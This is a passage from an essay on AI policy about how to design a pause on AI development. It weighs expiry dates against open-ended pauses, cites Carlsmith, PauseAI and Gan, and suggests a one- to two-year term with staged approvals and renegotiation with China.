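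Lawmakers can reduce this danger by giving limits an expiry date. If a pause ends unless a legislature votes to renew it, the people who want it to continue have to win that vote. Carlsmith suggests similar clauses to stop the bodies that oversee AI from entrenching themselves. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later when it had a new review process. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a pause will end, as Germany's three-month suspension shows.

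A fixed date can also end a pause too early, which is why PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* rejects one. The campaign group wants a pause to last until there is good enough consensus that people know how to develop aligned AI of any power. Meeting that standard could take decades, and may be impossible. But the longer a partial ban lasts, the larger the sudden jump in capabilities could be when it ends, a danger that *We're not ready* also raises.

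A better design would expire after perhaps a year or two and include the step-by-step approvals that Carlsmith favors, which resemble Asilomar's rules for experiments. A short term would also suit an agreement with China. If inspections become inadequate after about 19 months, as in Gan's example, the two governments should plan to renegotiate before then.
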